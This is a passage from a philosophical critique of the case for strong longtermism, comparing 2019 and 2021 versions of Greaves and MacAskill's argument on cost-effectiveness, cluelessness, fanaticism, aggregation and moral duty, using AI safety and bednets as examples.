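In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the interests of present people justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. They consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage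 points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a reduction in risk that saves one life at $7 million or more, so the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if only the benefits to them are counted.

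This test is much easier to pass than the bednet benchmark. Worldwide, the package would save at least 5 million lives in expectation, or about 0.00125 lives per $100, while bednets save 20 times as many for the same money. The package passes because the US government will pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, while a donor can save a life abroad for about $4,000. Shulman and Thornley therefore give governments a good reason to spend more, but they do not show that a donor should choose this package over bednets. They don't estimate the effect of the AI measures separately, and those measures might be more cost-effective than the package as a whole.

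Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument would justify too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy would. They think governments should fund measures such as refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

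### Person-affecting views and pessimism about the future

The figures for extinction risk count future lives, and people with a person-affecting view may not regard the absence of those lives as a loss. MichaelA objected that the 2019 paper understated the case for reducing extinction risk on such views, since extinction would also harm people alive at the time. But the numbers in the table are far too large to come from present lives alone.

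Pessimists also object that preventing extinction does harm if future lives will be bad on average. Asteroid and pandemic work mostly aims to prevent extinction, so neither example answers this objection. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill could answer both objections with climate change, world government and AI, but in 2021 they rely almost entirely on AI.

They reply that safety work could improve life under a ruling AI, or under a dictator who controls one, without changing how many people live. A pessimist can value this even if the lives remain bad, and so can people who hold most person-affecting views. The exception is a "narrow" view, on which outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill reject it as implausible for that reason. A "wide" view instead pairs the people in one outcome with those in the other and compares how well off they are.

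The reply is sound in principle, but the table does not show how strong it is. The 0.1% risk combines catastrophes that leave few people alive with ones that leave many people badly off, and Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate the two separately. If only a tenth of the risk came from the second kind, the restricted figure would fall to 10 lives per $100, still well above the figure for bednets.

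Greaves and MacAskill say that the population under a ruling AI might consist almost entirely of digital beings, but the restricted estimate gives no weight to digital sentience. For someone who accepts that estimate and a person-affecting view, the example therefore depends mainly on a regime with many human subjects, such as one led by a dictator who wants followers.

MacAskill (2025) has since argued, in *Better Futures*, that longtermists should pay more attention to how good the future is if humanity survives. He supposes an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, followed by a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. But these figures compare the sizes of the two problems, while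 Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on the benefit per dollar. MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against focusing on improving the surviving future, and concludes only that this work and reducing the risk of catastrophe are of roughly similar priority.

World government has also returned as an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. It describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of civilisation's future 5% less valuable. The expected value would be 95% of that of a safe and free future with the world government and 99% without it, so the safer choice is worse for the far future.

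## Uncertain effects, tiny probabilities and moral duty

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill considered the washing-out hypothesis the most serious objection to the axiological thesis. On this hypothesis, the expected effects of an action fade too quickly for the far future to dominate. Their 2021 list of weak points omits the hypothesis and instead includes the cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects, the treatment of cluelessness, and the question of whether expected value is too "fanatical" a guide when probabilities are tiny. They say all three need further research.

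They do not explain the new list. The list still partly includes the old objection, because an estimate of how far $1 billion can reduce the risk from AI is also an estimate of how far people can influence distant centuries. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote to the 2021 version that the distinction between washing-out and cluelessness is not completely clear. Still, they put much more emphasis on cluelessness in that version, which has a whole section on it, than in the 2019 paper, where they mention it by name only in a footnote.

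### Effects that nobody can foresee

Greaves and MacAskill grant that nobody can know what the far future will be like. Expected value is a method for choosing without such knowledge, so ignorance alone is no objection to their argument. They distinguish five forms a deeper problem might take: simple cluelessness, conscious unawareness, ambiguity aversion, arbitrariness and imprecision.

Simple cluelessness arises because even a trivial act, such as going shopping on one day rather than another, can change which people are born centuries later. Nobody can tell whether these changes are for the better, so they plausibly cancel out in expected value. Greaves and MacAskill reply that funding AI safety is different because its intended effect is more likely than the opposite one.

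Conscious unawareness means knowing that one has overlooked relevant considerations. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a person can add a catch-all state to her model, covering the possibilities she has not thought of, and still choose rationally on the information she has. She may have missed the best options, but their argument requires only one good option. The 2025 chapter keeps the medieval example and the catch-all.

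It is difficult to choose a value for the catch-all. Suppose the outcomes a donor can foresee have a 90% probability and an average value of 10, and the catch-all has the other 10%. If its value could be anything from −200 to 200, the expected value of her donation is between −11 and 29, and she cannot tell whether the donation does good or harm. Greaves and MacAskill do not explain how to choose the value. They say only that their cost-effectiveness figures are reasonable after allowing for unawareness. Their example of the medieval donor is not reassuring, because what he overlooked would have changed the direction of his efforts as well as their expected size.

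Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to pick. This preference seems to favour bednets, which resemble the first urn, over AI safety, which resembles the second. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill answered that bednets are ambiguous too, because their long-run effects are unclear. In 2021 they dropped this answer and relied on a distinction they had previously only raised, between ambiguity about the state of the world and ambiguity about the difference one makes to it.

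An example in a footnote shows why the distinction matters. Suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. Adding a $100 bet on black from the same urn guarantees you $100, even though the added bet is ambiguous on its own. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about the overall result. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, with published estimates from about 1% to 50%, and they see no reason to think that pandemic preparedness makes it more ambiguous. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though they cite philosophers who defend it.

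### Arbitrary and imprecise probabilities

The objection from arbitrariness is harder to answer. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill admitted to an uncomfortable feeling of picking numbers somewhat arbitrarily. In 2021 they consider what follows if evidence rules out very few probabilities: the case for strong longtermism may be little more than a report of its authors' own opinions. They have some sympathy with this, but reply that a set of opinions can be unreasonable even when no watertight argument refutes it. They give an example of such a set:

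- The expected number of future people is 10^14.
- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 0.001% of these catastrophes.

On these figures, $1 billion reduces the risk by 10^-10, so each $100 reduces it by 10^-17 and saves an expected 0.001 lives. Spending $100 on bednets does 25 times as much good. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable, but note that the issue is contentious.

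A sceptic does not need figures as pessimistic as those in Greaves and MacAskill's example. On the restricted estimate, their own inputs make AI safety 4,000 times as cost-effective as the bednet benchmark. The example is 100,000 times more pessimistic than those inputs, which is 25 times more than is needed to bring AI safety level with bednets. A risk of 0.01%, with $1 billion preventing one catastrophe in 40,000, would be enough. But the sceptic must also assume that the expected number of future people is low. With 10^18 people to come, even the figures that Greaves and MacAskill call unreasonable give 10 lives per $100, or 400 times the benchmark. A person who rejects the argument on these grounds must therefore doubt AI safety work and also be nearly certain that humanity will never settle space.

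Some philosophers think that evidence this thin does not support precise probabilities. They represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, and they count one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher on every function in the set. Greaves and MacAskill reply, much as before, that no reasonable set contains a function on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, but they find this less clear than the claim about precise probabilities.

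Critics are more concerned that the set may contain functions on which the work does net harm. In the earlier example, success has a 60% chance and equal harm a 40% chance, so $100 saves 20 lives on the restricted estimate. If the set also contains a more pessimistic function, with chances of 45% and 55%, then $100 causes a net loss of 10 lives on that function, and neither AI safety nor bednets is better. A bigger future widens the gap between the two results without settling which option is better.

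This also shows how much Greaves and MacAskill assume in their reply. On some accounts, a reasonable set must include every mixture of its members. A set containing both of these functions would then also contain a mixture on which the work saves exactly 0.001 lives per $100. To exclude that mixture, Greaves and MacAskill would have to exclude every function on which AI safety work does net harm. Their remark that success is more likely than harm may be right as a best guess, but it is a weak reason to rule out all contrary opinions.

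In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers what a person in this position should do. Under the maximality rule, she may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in her set. In the example, she may therefore give to either cause. He concludes that no compelling decision theory takes the depth of this uncertainty seriously, adopts a long-term perspective and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. Greaves and MacAskill accept that if every reasonable set includes functions on which far-future projects do no better than bednets, the axiological thesis is "at least not determinately true".

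### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Fanaticism is a problem even for someone with precise probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, 1,000 times that of the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Greaves and MacAskill agree that choosing the safe option seems at least permissible, and they call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

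Greaves and MacAskill's main defence is that the alternatives may be worse. They draw on Beckstead and Thomas, who consider a long sequence of gambles, each with a slightly lower probability of winning than the one before and a much larger prize. For example, the first option might save 1,000 lives for certain, with each step reducing the probability of winning by 1% of its current value and doubling the prize. Each step looks like an improvement. But after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is only one in a trillion, and if every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

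One can avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" carries over from step to step, but that has its own problems. Otherwise, one must hold that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call such views timid. They show that timidity leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes the ranking of options depend on things the options cannot affect, such as how life is going in a distant galaxy. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their argument, and they describe research on the alternatives as embryonic.

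They also argue that the relevant probabilities may not be so small. Nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride, even though the risk of death is about one in a million. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

AI is the only one of their worked examples that passes this test. Their figures for pandemics imply that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by about one in 2.2 million. Spending $1.2 billion on further asteroid detection would reduce it by only one in 300 billion. The test also leaves out a second small probability, the chance that the future is very large. A one in a trillion chance that humans settle the whole Milky Way would be enough on its own to produce the main estimate of 10^24 people. If the estimate came from that chance alone, $1 billion of AI safety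 work would have a 10^-17 chance of securing that enormous future. The restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement, largely avoids this difficulty.

Greaves and MacAskill concede more in the case of individuals. They suppose that $10 billion reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and calculate that a philanthropist who gives $10,000 reduces it by one in ten billion. This appears to be a slip. Her gift is one millionth of the total, so it reduces the risk by one in 100 billion. The printed answer would be correct if the total were $1 billion, the sum they use elsewhere for AI. The concession holds either way, because both numbers are far below the risks that people ordinarily act on. Wearing a seatbelt on a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this is why people wear seatbelts on short trips.

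Greaves and MacAskill therefore allow that the probabilities may be too small for individuals but not for society. This is a considerable concession, because the main example in 2019 was an individual with $10,000 to give. It may help explain why the main example in 2021 is a society, though they do not say so.

The old objection about fading effects leads to the same difficulty. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) builds two models of projects whose effects become harder to predict over time. In one, humanity spreads through space in an expanding sphere, so the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing. Tarsney grants longtermists total utilitarianism, precise probabilities and expected value, but chooses empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to them. The case for longtermism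 looks robust if people maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomically valuable outcomes.

As a simplified example, suppose that a project improves the world, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of some unrelated event undoing the gain. The gain then lasts 1,000 years on average. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the world is much more stable, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. The expected duration rises to about 11,000 years, and more than 90% of it comes from that 0.1% chance.

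This may be why the washing-out objection is no longer first on the list of weak points. Someone who accepts expected value reasoning can often answer it by giving a small probability to very long-lasting effects. The dispute is then about whether a conclusion should rest on such small probabilities. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2019 version of Tarsney's paper, but they do not credit it with changing their view.

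### The argument about duty

The deontic thesis depends on a link between what is best and what people ought to do. Under two kinds of moral rule, people are not always obliged to do what is best. Side-constraints forbid certain acts, such as torture, even when they would have good results. Prerogatives permit people to favour their own interests and those of their families. In their stakes-sensitivity argument, Greaves and MacAskill claim that such rules have less force when a great deal is at stake. In wartime, for example, people may have a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives.

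| Premise | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| About high stakes | Very high stakes tend to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, so one ought to do whatever is best | When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option |
| About the decisions | The best options for the far future are enormously better overall than the best for the near future | The most important decisions today meet all three conditions |

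The 2021 principle is much easier to accept. Someone can accept it and still hold that one may always save one's own child, or that one must never torture anyone, whatever the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill compare it to Peter Singer's principle that people ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

They also added a footnote on whether the long-term good could justify atrocities. Their example is the French Revolution, which may have helped bring about a more liberal and democratic world. They deny that this would justify the guillotine, because constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. In the 2019 principle, only the word "tend" excluded such cases.

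The more modest principle makes the argument depend more on the claim about present decisions. That claim is most plausible when someone is choosing a career or deciding where to donate a fixed amount. It is less clear for decisions about how much a person or a society should give up in total. Greaves and MacAskill have no new answer to the objection that morality would then demand too much, but they think that even if there is a limit on required sacrifice, rich societies are nowhere near it.

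Greaves and MacAskill say the stakes are high enough "at least on our main and low estimates" of the number of future people. They do not claim this for the restricted estimate, although they argue that the axiological thesis holds on all three. The argument about duty therefore relies more on space settlement and digital sentience than the argument for the axiological thesis does, and is more exposed to the worry about fanaticism.

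### Small benefits to many people

Non-aggregationists hold that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill illustrated the problem with a choice between saving Alice for certain and holding a lottery to save one of a million other people. One person lives either way, but a non-aggregationist who judges benefits ex ante, by each person's prospects before the draw, must save Alice, because she gains a whole life while each of the others gains only a one in a million chance of being saved. Far-future projects resemble the lottery in that they give each of many people only a tiny chance of benefiting.

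In both versions, they reply that this view would rule out too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, makes only a tiny expected difference to any other person, yet may still have a duty to act. In 2021 they add that the most natural explanation for such duties is the size of the stakes. But a soldier or a voter may instead owe a fair share of a common effort, and a person who reduces her carbon emissions may be avoiding harm to others rather than helping them. Neither explanation extends easily to AI safety grants. As the anonymous referee noted, the examples also do not require anyone to give up the chance to save identified people.

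Bednets do not save identified people either. In a footnote to the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill point out that it takes many hundreds of nets to save one life, so non-aggregationists might prefer giving cash to people chosen in advance. Still, a net benefits its user much more than AI safety spending benefits any one person. If a net gives its user a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, this is 10 million times the reduction in risk that anyone gets from $10,000 spent on AI safety, but only 100 times the reduction from $1 billion.

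The smaller gap could matter on partially aggregative views, which add up weaker claims only if they are strong enough compared with the competing claims. On such a view, many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Whether a claim one hundredth as strong counts depends on the view's threshold. So this objection, like fanaticism, is a more serious problem for the thesis when applied to individual donors than to governments. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill counted this kind of split between individual and collective duty against non-aggregationism. They omitted that argument in 2021, when their own discussion of fanaticism allowed a similar split.

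Karri Heikkinen argues in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022) that the thesis conflicts with a range of non-aggregative and partially aggregative views. Heikkinen thinks the conflict is serious enough that longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to adjust their own. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* (2025), a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Emma Curran argues that projects to reduce catastrophic risk typically give future people only very weak claims to help, whether one judges these claims ex ante or ex post. Even a project that could save whole lives will very probably make no difference. If Heikkinen and Curran are right, Greaves and MacAskill cannot say that the duty they defend follows on every plausible non-consequentialist theory unless they first show that these views are implausible. The examples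 of voting and war are not enough to show this.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Another objection is that benefits carry less moral weight when producing them also changes who comes into existence. A climate policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. After a century or two, the people living in the cooler climate would not have existed without the policy, so it has not made any of them better off than they would otherwise have been.

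Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly still ought to fight climate change. In 2019 they said the objection would mean governments never have a duty to take significant action. In 2021 they said, more carefully, that it risks giving concern for people's welfare no role in explaining that duty. They added that almost all the expected damage falls on people not yet born.

Someone who raises the objection can still explain the duty differently, for instance by saying that each generation must leave the next a habitable planet. But this explanation would also support preventing a lasting dictatorship that uses AI to rule, since many future people would live under it. It gives less support to preventing extinction for the sake of future people, because after extinction there would be no later generation that could have been wronged. Those who accept the objection could still have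 a strong duty to protect people now alive from the same catastrophes.
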